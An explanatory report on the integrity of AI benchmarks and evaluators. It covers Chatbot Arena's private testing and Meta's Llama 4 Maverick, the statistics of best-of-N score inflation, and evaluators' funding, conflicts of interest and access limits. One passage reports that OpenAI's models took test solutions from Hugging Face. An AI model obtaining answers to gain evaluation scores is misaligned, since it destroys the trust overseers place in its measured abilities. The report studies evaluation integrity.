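The launch announcement also showed how much a few problems can change the comparison between companies. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI first listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8%, then 78% and later 83%, while Astra's score stayed the same. On 41 problems, those figures correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. OpenAI said scores vary with the exact model version and test setup, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates.

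### Selling access on equal terms

By contrast, Epoch AI alone owns FrontierMath: Open Problems and publishes its problems, so no company gets early access to an answer key. No mathematician had solved the problems when Epoch AI included them. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supported the first version, which had 14 problems when Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* presented it in January 2026. The collection had grown to 50 by the end of July.

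Epoch AI sells access to the verifiers, programs that check whether a proposed solution is correct. Any party can buy access, and Epoch AI has committed to offering it uniformly and never exclusively. If a verifier accepts a solution, the buyer must tell Epoch AI and the mathematician who contributed the problem. The proceeds help pay for new problems. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only buyer so far, so the project still receives money from a company whose models it tests. But OpenAI's competitors can buy the same access, and the terms are public.

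A verifier could still help its owner build stronger models, because a developer can use it as the grader in a training environment. But solving a problem doesn't always require access to its verifier. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. A short program can check that property. In August 2026 an Anthropic researcher reported a solution by three people and Claude, although Anthropic had not bought access to Epoch AI's verifiers.

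A company can also make a public benchmark it doesn't own less useful by publishing solutions to its problems. FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI's set of 68 open problems, appeared in September 2026 with its code and questions freely available. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical proofs, which solved many of the problems, according to the benchmark's results page. Later models may learn those proofs in training, so Epoch AI plans to compare models only on problems that were still unsolved when their training data ended.

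## Selective testing on leaderboards: Chatbot Arena

A developer can gain from private testing even when a benchmark has no answer key that a company could own. Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard later renamed LMArena and then Arena, has no fixed set of problems. Anyone can enter a question on its website and vote between two anonymous answers. But the operator decides which models appear and how often, and it lets developers test unreleased models privately.

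### From votes to ratings

The website reveals the models' names only after the user has voted. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes for models whose names are already visible don't count toward the ranking.

Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. If R₁ and R₂ are the ratings of two models, the chance that a user prefers the first, leaving out ties, is

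P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

A lead of 20 points gives a 53% chance of winning a vote, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%. Two models can be compared even if they are never matched directly, as long as they are linked through other opponents. The method assumes that each model's results are a fair sample of how well it does. That assumption fails if a developer tests many versions and publishes only the one with the best results.

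### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download. Meta's announcement credited the model's second-place leaderboard score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version". The programmer Simon Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, at first took the score for the released model's rating, until he noticed that wording in the announcement.

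Willison (2025) also quoted the operator as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. The operator published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head comparisons, which it calls battles. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

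When the operator tested the released version, it ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* includes a social media post that ranked the released version 32nd.

Meta had labelled the listed model "Experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not expressly forbid customised versions. In remarks that Willison excerpted, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said it had been relatively easy to tune a version of Maverick that could rank near the top. He added that the released version had no such tuning and that many benchmarks were easy to game.

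### The search for private versions

Three weeks after the Maverick dispute, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested at least 27 versions privately before the release. The study began at Cohere, which develops its own models. In 2024, its staff noticed that their model appeared less often than commercial rivals. They asked the operator why and learned that some developers were testing several versions at once. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere and so had a stake in the result, which the paper discloses. Others came from universities and a nonprofit.

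The study covers 243 models from 42 developers and about 2 million battles, although Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances* reports more than 2.8 million battles. The researchers looked for private versions by collecting about 5,800 battles from the website between January and March 2025 and asking unnamed models who had made them.

Based on the answers, the researchers counted 27 versions from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard, plus another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for questions about images. They found none from university labs. These counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about who made it. Meta was also preparing Llama 4 during this period, and other developers may have tested more versions at other times.

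### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose a developer tests N equally good versions of a model, each with a true rating R. Every version gets a limited number of votes, so version i receives a rating of R + eᵢ, where eᵢ is a random error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the standard error. If the developer publishes only the highest rating, the average excess over the true value is

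excess = E[max(e₁, e₂, …, e_N)] = c(N) × σ.

Here c(N) is the average maximum of N independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With one version, c is 0 because a single error is as likely to be negative as positive. With 27 identical versions, c is 2.00, so the highest score is on average about two standard errors too high.

With n votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 347/√n rating points, or 11 points after 1,000 votes. The excess for 27 versions is then about 22 points, which makes an even match look like a 53% chance of winning.

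| Versions tested | Excess in standard errors | Excess after 1,000 votes each | Excess left after 2,000 fresh votes for the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 6 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 7 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 8 points |

New votes reduce the excess because the developer could not have selected for luck in them. If a rating combines 1,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, about a third of the original excess remains, and none remains if the operator discards the old votes.

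Singh and colleagues tested the effect on the leaderboard itself. They submitted two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference was only noise because the confidence intervals overlapped. It was right, since two identical models with standard errors of 11 points would differ by 12 points on average. But a developer that can choose to publish the higher score benefits from this noise.

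#### When the versions really differ

In practice, a developer's versions differ in quality, so the winner's lead is partly real. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of τ, the measured ratings have a standard deviation of √(σ² + τ²), and on average the real share of the winner's lead is

τ² / (σ² + τ²).

With σ at 11 points and τ at 20, the best of 27 versions would score about 46 points above the average version. About 35 of those points would be real, and the other 11 would be luck that fresh votes would eventually remove.

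LMArena considers the real part of the gain a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Voters would prefer the chosen version, but a competitor with equally good engineers and only one test would be 35 points behind on average. The chosen version might also be better only at what Arena's voters like, such as long and cheerful answers.

Luck alone probably doesn't explain Maverick's fall from second place to 32nd. The two identical Aya copies scored 17 points apart, a gap of only a few places, and choosing the best of 27 equal versions would add only slightly more than 17 points. Meta's tuning for human preference is a more likely cause.

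### The operator's reply

LMArena did not dispute the number of private versions, but it rejected the estimate of their effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated the gain from testing more versions. Their paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena pointed out that the result depended on a spread of ratings the researchers had chosen. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would fall to zero as new votes arrived.

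The formula above gives about 14 points for the same case, so LMArena's figure is plausible as the effect of luck alone, and its objection to the 100-point claim is sound. The study is still right that selecting the best result raises the published score. Even LMArena estimates some increase until enough new votes come in.

The operator also said it published a score only for the model a developer released. Willison thought this missed the main point, because a developer could use the private scores to decide which model to release.

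It is less clear whether the operator treated some developers better than others. LMArena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. It said large companies submitted more because they built more. It had also tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But Cohere had submitted no private versions until it learned about the practice, and some of Cohere's tests were part of the study. LMArena also promised to state that every developer could test several versions, which suggests its earlier rules had not made this clear.

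### Who receives the questions

Each battle also gives developers useful data. The user's question goes to two models, and developers that run their own models can record it. Under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, a developer testing an unreleased model could receive a sample of up to 20% of the votes.

Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of this data from the number of battles its models took part in. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Another 41 models with fully open-source licences received 8.9%.

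LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard's battles, not the 8.8% it said the study had claimed. Most of the difference comes from what each side counted, since the study's open-weight and open-source shares add up to 38.6%. Both sides accept that OpenAI and Google had large shares, but they disagree about whether this was fair. LMArena said that it showed the best models more often to improve users' experience, and that the largest companies had several of them.

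On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of the battles, while no model from Reka, a smaller company, exceeded 3.3%. Retirement also affected who received data. The operator listed 47 models as retired, but the researchers found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing. This had happened to about 88% of open models and 80% of proprietary ones, a fairly small difference.

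Retiring models can also distort the ratings. If users start asking more programming questions, a retired model that is good at programming keeps a rating based mostly on other subjects. The Bradley-Terry model can't correct for this, because it assumes that the mix of questions stays the same.

#### What the data is worth for training

To measure the value of Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model with seven billion weights. Arena data made up 0%, 30% and 70% of their training examples, and each version received the same amount of training. The researchers tested the versions on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. For each question, GPT-4o chose between the version's answer and one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

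| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the score on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, fell slightly. So the training helped the model with Arena-style questions without adding to its general knowledge.

LMArena correctly objected that the experiment used an AI judge and a fixed test, and therefore did not show a 112% gain on the live leaderboard. The researchers chose the test, ArenaHard, because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that correlation could be weaker for a model trained specifically on Arena data. The experiment also replaced other training examples, including mathematics and code, with Arena conversations, so it doesn't show whether conversations from another source would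 have worked as well.

New questions don't fully protect the leaderboard from this kind of training, because users often repeat questions. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-question conversations that Cohere had received from the website. On average, about a fifth of each month's questions were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared word for word in January 2025. A developer with a large sample of one month's questions therefore already has some of the next month's.

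### From student project to company

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, funded by grants and donations. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekâ testlerinin kalbi şirketleşiyor* lists Google's data-science platform Kaggle, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the AI company Together AI among its supporters. Google was therefore supporting the leaderboard while competing on it even before Chatbot Arena became a company.

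The founders incorporated in April 2025, the month of the Maverick dispute and the study. In May they raised $100 million from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment arm, at a reported valuation of $600 million, according to PYMNTS's *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models* (2025). By October 2026 the company was worth $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

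LMArena launched its paid evaluation service in September 2025. In a press release, LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that used its evaluations to improve their models. *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*, by Roof and Drew, also lists Microsoft as a customer. When annualised revenue passed $100 million, chief executive Anastasios Angelopoulos thanked more than 10 million users for their conversations and votes (*$100M in eight months*).

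Customers pay by usage, and Sacra, which researches private companies, says revenue grows with the number of battles, votes and questions a customer runs. The company behind Chatbot Arena therefore earns more when developers test more, although its public rules don't specify whether it charges for private tests on the leaderboard itself.

According to The Next Web, Angelopoulos said that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which help developers refine their models. Developers thus pay Arena partly for help in building better models, and the people who vote to inform the public about AI also help to improve it.

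### The rules in 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the rules in force in October 2026. Some address the complaints of 2025, but the rules still allow private testing of several versions of a model.

| What Singh and colleagues recommended | Arena's rule in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every tested version's score, with no withdrawals | Developers can withdraw an unreleased model, and receive results privately |
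| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Developers can test several, within the system's capacity |
| Retire proprietary and open models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Choose battles that reduce uncertainty in the ratings fastest | Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing |
| List every retired model | A public list records retired models |

The rule on how often models appear has changed most. Under an earlier policy, LMArena was more likely to show a public model if its rating was higher or more uncertain. The April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* said models typically had an equal chance of appearing, but still mentioned extra appearances for new and leading models. The October version no longer mentions these, though it allows adjustments for the user experience.

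Arena now has a direct safeguard against a repeat of the Maverick case. A developer that wants a score listed at launch, before general release, must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

The remedy for luck in private tests is weaker. In 2025 LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The current rule covers every model that a developer first tested anonymously, but it requires only "enough" fresh votes and lets Arena keep the old ones. Arena is able to discard old votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2026 Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from that month onward. Discarding old votes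 for every model would remove the luck completely.

Private testing can also take up much of voters' time. Each battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased model whose score the public may never see.

Arena is more open about its methods. It publishes its ranking software and part of its data, and explains corrections in its changelog. In May 2026, for example, it began counting votes from a new kind of battle that interrupts an ordinary chat. It found that these votes favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one the user had been chatting with, and it adjusted the ratings for both biases. Outsiders can use the published data to check such corrections, but not to count the private versions a developer tried.

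### Other commercial testers

Design Arena, where users vote on designs made by AI models, has a similar business. Sacra's *Design Arena* reports that the website had about 5.3 million users in August 2026 but only about 10 employees, and that most of its income came from AI developers. Developers pay for private evaluations, data on users' preferences and launch-day tests of their models, while the public uses the website for free.

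Artificial Analysis sells data subscriptions that both buyers and makers of AI can use, and it promises that developers can't pay for results or a listing. Arena's leaderboard policy contains no similar promise, though it applies the same listing rules to every developer. Readers can't learn from either commitment how much of a tester's income comes from the companies at the top of its ranking. They could learn this from a list of customers with each one's share of revenue. A count of private versions beside each published score would also help.

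## Funding and conflicts of interest among evaluators

An evaluator can depend on AI developers even if it sells them nothing. It may run its tests on free computing credits from developers, or employ people who own shares in the company they are testing. These are conflicts of interest because the evaluator or its staff could gain or lose from what they find. A result can be correct despite a conflict, but readers have a reason to ask who made the decisions behind it.

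### What money can change

Running a benchmark involves many small decisions. Suppose a model answers the invented problem about multiples with "200, or 233 if you include numbers divisible by both". One evaluator would accept this and another would reject it. On a benchmark of 200 questions, six such answers are worth 3 percentage points, which may determine which company ranks first. An evaluator can also keep improving its prompts for one company's model and stop early for another's, or repeat a test that went badly. Or it can leave a score unpublished, so that readers have no chance to question it.

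| Source of dependence | Example | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | A developer pays for each evaluation | The wording of the findings, and whether bad ones appear |
| Company grants | A developer supports a professor's laboratory | Which topics the laboratory studies |
| Free computing credits | A developer lets an evaluator use its models without charge | How hard the evaluator presses that developer |
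| Shares | A tester owns stock in the company | Close decisions in grading |
| Future work or jobs | A tester hopes to join the company | How bluntly the tester criticises it |
| One main funder | A single donor provides most of the budget | Which skills and dangers the evaluator tests |

Evaluators who are paid fees face pressure mainly because they want their contracts renewed. Suppose an evaluator earns $4 million a year, including $1 million from one developer, and expects an unflattering report to cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 50%. Publishing the report would cost it $400,000 in expected income, or 10% of its revenue. The same loss would be only 0.1% of revenue for a firm that earns $400 million a year. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked whether an auditor's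 business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report.

A developer that pays for an evaluation usually wants a high score in mathematics but a low one on a test of skills for making biological weapons. But Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* argues that developers can also benefit from alarming results, because a model that seems dangerous also seems powerful. Alarming results attract attention too, and Leicht observes that a model misbehaving in 1% of trials makes almost as good a headline as one misbehaving in 50%. An evaluator that needs publicity therefore has a reason to choose dramatic tests even if no developer pays it.

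Free credits from a company save an evaluator money, but the company can withdraw them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who controlled the computing power, data, funding and model access in 12 African evaluation projects. The researchers treat evaluators as controlling a philanthropic grant for the period it covers, but as only partly controlling a company's credits. Evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control these resources never achieved more than partial independence, partly because the researchers count secure access to resources as part of independence. They also cite Meredith Whittaker's argument that researchers who rely on a company's infrastructure may avoid findings that could endanger their access, even if nobody censors them.

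Individual testers have a conflict of interest if they own shares in the company they evaluate. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that some people with the right skills come from AI companies and usually have to wait before they can sell their shares. If a tester holds $1 million of a developer's stock, a report that lowers the price by 2% costs them $20,000. A tester's hope of a future job can also create a conflict, which is harder to police because there is no payment to disclose.

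### Disclosure in academic research

Academics mostly deal with conflicts of interest by disclosing them. Company money reaches universities as grants, fellowships and donated computing power. Investor.bg's *OpenAI е дарила 7,5 млн. долара преди преструктурирането си през 2024 г* reports that OpenAI's nonprofit gave away $7.5 million in 2024, nearly three times as much as in 2023. Most of the money went to AI research, and more than 10 universities received grants. Companies also build many of the benchmarks that academics study.

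*When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, the 2026 study of saturation, discloses in its conflict statement that some members of the research coalition behind it, including coauthors, had contributed to models or reported evaluations that the study analyses. The researchers say they applied the same procedure to every benchmark regardless of who had worked on it.

The paper's 37 authors include people at Scale AI, Cohere, Hugging Face and IBM Research. According to the acknowledgements, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google partly fund Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University, one of the study's seven advisers, who also receives money from American government agencies and foundations. Another author has a Google fellowship, and a third used donated computing power.

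The conflict statement discloses that conflicts exist but not which benchmarks they might affect. For example, Scale AI helped build Humanity's Last Exam, which was found to be one of the less saturated benchmarks. The statement doesn't specify whether the author from Scale AI worked on that benchmark's entry. A more useful statement would list, for each benchmark, any author who helped build it.

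The study left little room for favouritism. The index comes from a formula applied to published scores, and a second person reviewed every entry. The researchers had more freedom in choosing among competing leaderboards and in deciding to divide by √n instead of n, but it is hard to see what OpenAI or Google would gain from either choice. The study concluded that secrecy doesn't prevent saturation, and Scale AI, which keeps private test sets, would probably have preferred the opposite result. The researchers also published their data and code, which protects readers better than the conflict statement does because a sceptic can redo the calculation with a different formula.

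Disclosure also can't reveal when a conflict of interest keeps research from being started, because there is no paper in which to include a conflict statement. For example, a professor whose laboratory needs a company's grant may never propose a benchmark on which that company's models would look bad.

### METR's money and rules

METR has stricter funding rules than most academics. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. Its donors include the Pew and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences, people at the trading firm Jane Street, and several funds that pool donations. It also receives money from UK AISI and has a small contract with the European AI Office.

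METR's first large grant came through The Audacious Project, which brings together wealthy donors. RAND (2024) announced that the project had committed about $38 million to a collaboration between METR and RAND, an American research institute. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months, while its contributions for all of 2024 came to $13.6 million, according to CNBC. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubles the $71 million to get $142 million a year, which assumes that donors will keep making commitments at the same pace.

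METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing any that remain in its reports on companies. That policy was tested in 2026, after OpenAI's models took test solutions from Hugging Face and OpenAI asked two METR employees and a contractor to investigate. METR accepted no payment. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

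METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. But a good conflict rule has to cover posts under discussion, not just those already held, and outsiders can rarely find out when such discussions began. Curi also mentions an Anthropic employee who left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials answer that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from leading developers are well suited to testing models. Both points are reasonable and explain why the conflicts are common, but they don't make the conflicts less serious.

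METR still depends on developers, mainly for free access to their models, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. METR calls the amount of free use "significant". Its staff use the models for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a developer that withdrew free access would also disrupt METR's daily work. METR could reduce this risk by paying for its everyday use and accepting free access only for evaluations, though it would then have less money for staff.

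Staff may also be tempted by jobs at the companies they test. METR's *Careers* page says its base salaries compete with those of the top developers, which should reduce the temptation. However, METR is a nonprofit, so it cannot offer company shares on top of base salary.

Unlike METR, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, charges developers for its work. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it charges market rates but refuses any payment tied to results, turns down other grants from companies it evaluates, and removes staff with a financial interest from the work. A market fee has a clear price and pays for a defined service, while nobody outside METR and the developers knows what METR's free access is worth. But Apollo Research has to worry about whether developers will renew their contracts, which METR does not.

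### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard that METR helped write. It sets minimum conditions for individual evaluations, so an organisation could meet them in one project but not in another. The conditions below combine descriptions of the standard from Adan et al. and Dave et al.

| Condition | What it requires | What it guards against |
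|---|---|---|
| Model access | Freedom to send any questions, and ideally access to the model's internal workings | A developer choosing the questions |
| Computing power | Enough to explore and to repeat tests | Conclusions from one lucky or unlucky run |
| Time | Enough for a thorough assessment | A rushed test that misses what the model can do |
| Analytic autonomy | The evaluator controls the scope, methods and presentation | A developer narrowing the test or softening the report |
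| Transparency | The evaluator explains its methods | Choices that readers can't examine |
| Payment | Pay does not depend on the result | A reward for a favourable finding |
| Recusal | People with a conflict stay out of the work | Personal interests influencing a decision |

The payment condition rules out a contract that pays $100,000 if a model passes and nothing if it fails, but it allows a flat fee of $100,000 even if both sides know the developer won't return after a bad report. The evaluator in the earlier example would still lose $400,000 in expected income. A five-year contract that the developer couldn't cancel would reduce this pressure until the last year or so, when the evaluator would again be hoping for a renewal.

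Recusal is easiest in a large organisation. If three of an evaluator's five specialists in a subject once worked for the developer and still own its shares, only two can take part. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so even one or two recusals could matter. Recusal also doesn't remove a conflict that affects everyone in the organisation, such as reliance on free credits.

Adan and colleagues point out that the standard can only be applied to evaluators with enough access. A group that developers won't work with, or that can't afford the computing power, can't meet the conditions however honest it is. In the joint tests run by an international network of government institutes, for example, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks and translated test data for an exercise on AI agents, but there is no record that it ran a model. It therefore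 had some influence over what the network tested but lacked the means to check the results.

### Who could pay instead

Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture to place staff from Faculty, Accenture's AI business, inside Anthropic as embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic wrote on its blog that it was paying directly because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

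#### A pooled levy

Koivula and Tlaie propose that each large developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. For companies that spend $19 billion to $100 billion, this is about $10 million to $50 million each, roughly what a large American company pays for its financial audit. Five such companies would provide $50 million to $250 million, compared with the $71 million that donors promised METR.

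The fund, run by an independent nonprofit, would choose and pay the evaluators. It would also replace a developer's evaluator after a set period, so that the two did not become too close. A developer that disliked a report could no longer punish the evaluator by cancelling its contract. But if contributions were voluntary, the developer could stop paying into the fund, and the fund's managers might hesitate to choose evaluators known for harsh reports.

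The AI Safety Fund, which Koivula and Tlaie take as a model, is a fragile example. It was first based at the Meridian Institute, an American nonprofit that later announced it was dissolving. OpenAI's nonprofit gave the fund $1 million in 2024, its largest gift of the year but only a tenth of the lowest contribution under the proposed levy. The levy also needs a careful definition of spending, because a developer that rents its computing power would owe much less than one that builds data centres, even if they trained equally large models.

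#### Public money

A company would find it harder to withdraw taxes than a donation to a fund. METR already receives some public money, but governments may want something in return too. A government that hopes its own companies will lead in AI might prefer that they score well, while one that has already proposed a law might want evidence to support it. Budgets can also change after an election. An evaluator funded by several governments would depend less on any one of them. Curi reported in September 2026 that the White House preferred the industry to police itself, so substantial US federal money seemed unlikely soon.

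#### Licensing and assignment

Fathom, an American policy nonprofit, proposes that governments license independent verification organisations to check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on developers for revenue may "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom helped to draft the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 that includes the licensing proposal. California's governor signed two related bills in September, one of which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

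A licence helps only if the government is willing to revoke it. If developers can choose among the licensed organisations and pay them directly, they can pick the most lenient one that has kept its licence. Having a fund or public agency assign the evaluator removes that choice. Assignment could be combined with licensing and either kind of funding. But an assigned evaluator that doesn't know a company's systems may need weeks to learn them, and few organisations can do the work.

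### What happened in auditing

Koivula and Tlaie support their proposal with the case of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron and overlooked signs of fraud. They say research on financial auditing shows that such incentives systematically bias findings in management's favour.

Research on whether fees for non-audit services compromise auditors is divided. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies paying their auditors more for these services showed more signs of adjusting their reported profits. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link between the fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might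 not survive. Neither study assigned fees at random, so the companies that bought more non-audit services may have differed in other ways. Auditors also have reputations to protect, as Arthur Andersen's collapse after the Enron scandal showed.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) gives stronger evidence, from an experiment on pollution audits at industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less.

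The plants in that group got all these changes together, so pooled payment alone might have achieved less. The repeat measurements may matter most for AI. A second evaluator can rerun a public benchmark on a public model, which makes a false score easier to expose than false financial accounts. If the problems are secret or the developer has withdrawn the model, the second evaluator needs cooperation from whoever holds the problems or the model. A fund that assigned evaluators could set aside money for repeat tests and require developers to keep the tested model available for a few months.

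Auditing also has detailed accounting rules, and investors can sue an auditor that ignores them. AI evaluators agree much less on what a proper test is. Two honest evaluators can give the same model different scores by using different tools, which makes a biased score harder to recognise.

### Donors with views of their own

Philanthropic funding protects evaluators from developers' influence, but donors may also care a great deal about what the tests find. Leicht notes that many prominent evaluators share their funders with policy groups that campaign for mandatory evaluations. Such mandates would create work for organisations that the same donors support. Leicht also mentions Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, while involved in Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Hendrycks resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks the bill lost political support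 because of it.

Donors' views probably influence the choice of tests more than the scores. METR's stated purpose is to learn whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, so it measures how well models work alone. A donor who worried mainly about jobs or disinformation would pay for other benchmarks. Open Philanthropy's programme for agent benchmarks sought tasks that could change minds on both sides, but it still focused on the dangers the funder had in mind.

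Some donors also have a financial interest in AI companies. In September 2026 Kevin Bass, who writes a newsletter, alleged that Anthropic shares owned by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund the philanthropic organisations Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, and that these support METR. Protos reported the allegation without checking it, and cited a Forbes estimate that Moskovitz and his wife had donated a stake of up to 0.8% of Anthropic, worth more than $7 billion at the company's valuation in May.

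Moskovitz replied that the shares belong entirely to the couple's foundation and bring them no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares had not gone to his organisation. Neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures appears on METR's public list of supporters, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds whose money may come from many places.

The sums are large enough to take the worry seriously. If a harsh report lowered Anthropic's value by 1%, a 0.8% stake would lose about $77 million, more than donors had promised METR in six months. For this to bias METR's work, though, the donor would have to put the value of the shares ahead of the foundation's purpose and be able to influence METR. Bass's allegation concerns where the money comes from and doesn't establish that anyone changed a result.

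Funders have conflict rules too. Coefficient Giving bans its staff from trading in companies on a restricted list, and generally encourages them to be observers on other organisations' boards rather than members. These rules cover employees' own investments and positions, but not a major donor's stake in a company that grantees evaluate. A foundation could sell such shares or disclose them to every evaluator it supports.

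Having many donors is better protection, because an evaluator can survive losing one. METR's donor list includes large general foundations and funders focused on AI risk, but it doesn't give amounts, so readers can't tell whether a few donors provide most of the money. Publishing each donor's share of the budget would show this.

Leicht would go further and separate evaluators from the campaign for AI safety altogether. They would become ordinary businesses, and governments and civil society groups would decide which tests to order. Such businesses already interest investors. Vals AI, which builds industry-specific benchmarks, raised $40 million in August 2026. But the plan works only if governments and civil society groups have enough money to be the main customers. Otherwise evaluators would have to sell to developers, and could again lose the next contract over an unflattering report.

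## Access to models and the right to publish

Even an evaluator that takes no money from AI companies needs access to their models, and only the developer can provide it before release. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, points out that companies give this access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on their "good side". Although a company pays no fee to a group like METR, it can respond to a report it dislikes by denying the group pre-release access to its next model.

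### From the invitation to the report

The developer of an unreleased model decides whether to invite an evaluator to test it. If it does, the two usually sign a contract, which may forbid the evaluator from revealing what it learns. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for its own information. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

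The developer also decides how fast and for how long the evaluator can work. A test of 200 tasks, with four attempts at each task and 100 requests to the model per attempt, needs 80,000 requests. At a limit of 20 requests a minute, that takes almost three days. If three other testers share the limit equally, it takes 11 days. An evaluator sharing the limit who had only three days could make one attempt at each task. For a model that solves every task half the time, the standard error from chance variation between attempts would then rise from 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points.

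Testers described similar conditions in July 2026. According to Axios, some had days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Researchers often shared a single access point with other testers and hit its usage limit before they could finish a thorough test. A model can look safer than it is if testers have too little time to draw out its dangerous capabilities.

A developer can also end its cooperation partway through. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an early 2026 pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Any of the four companies could withdraw at any point.

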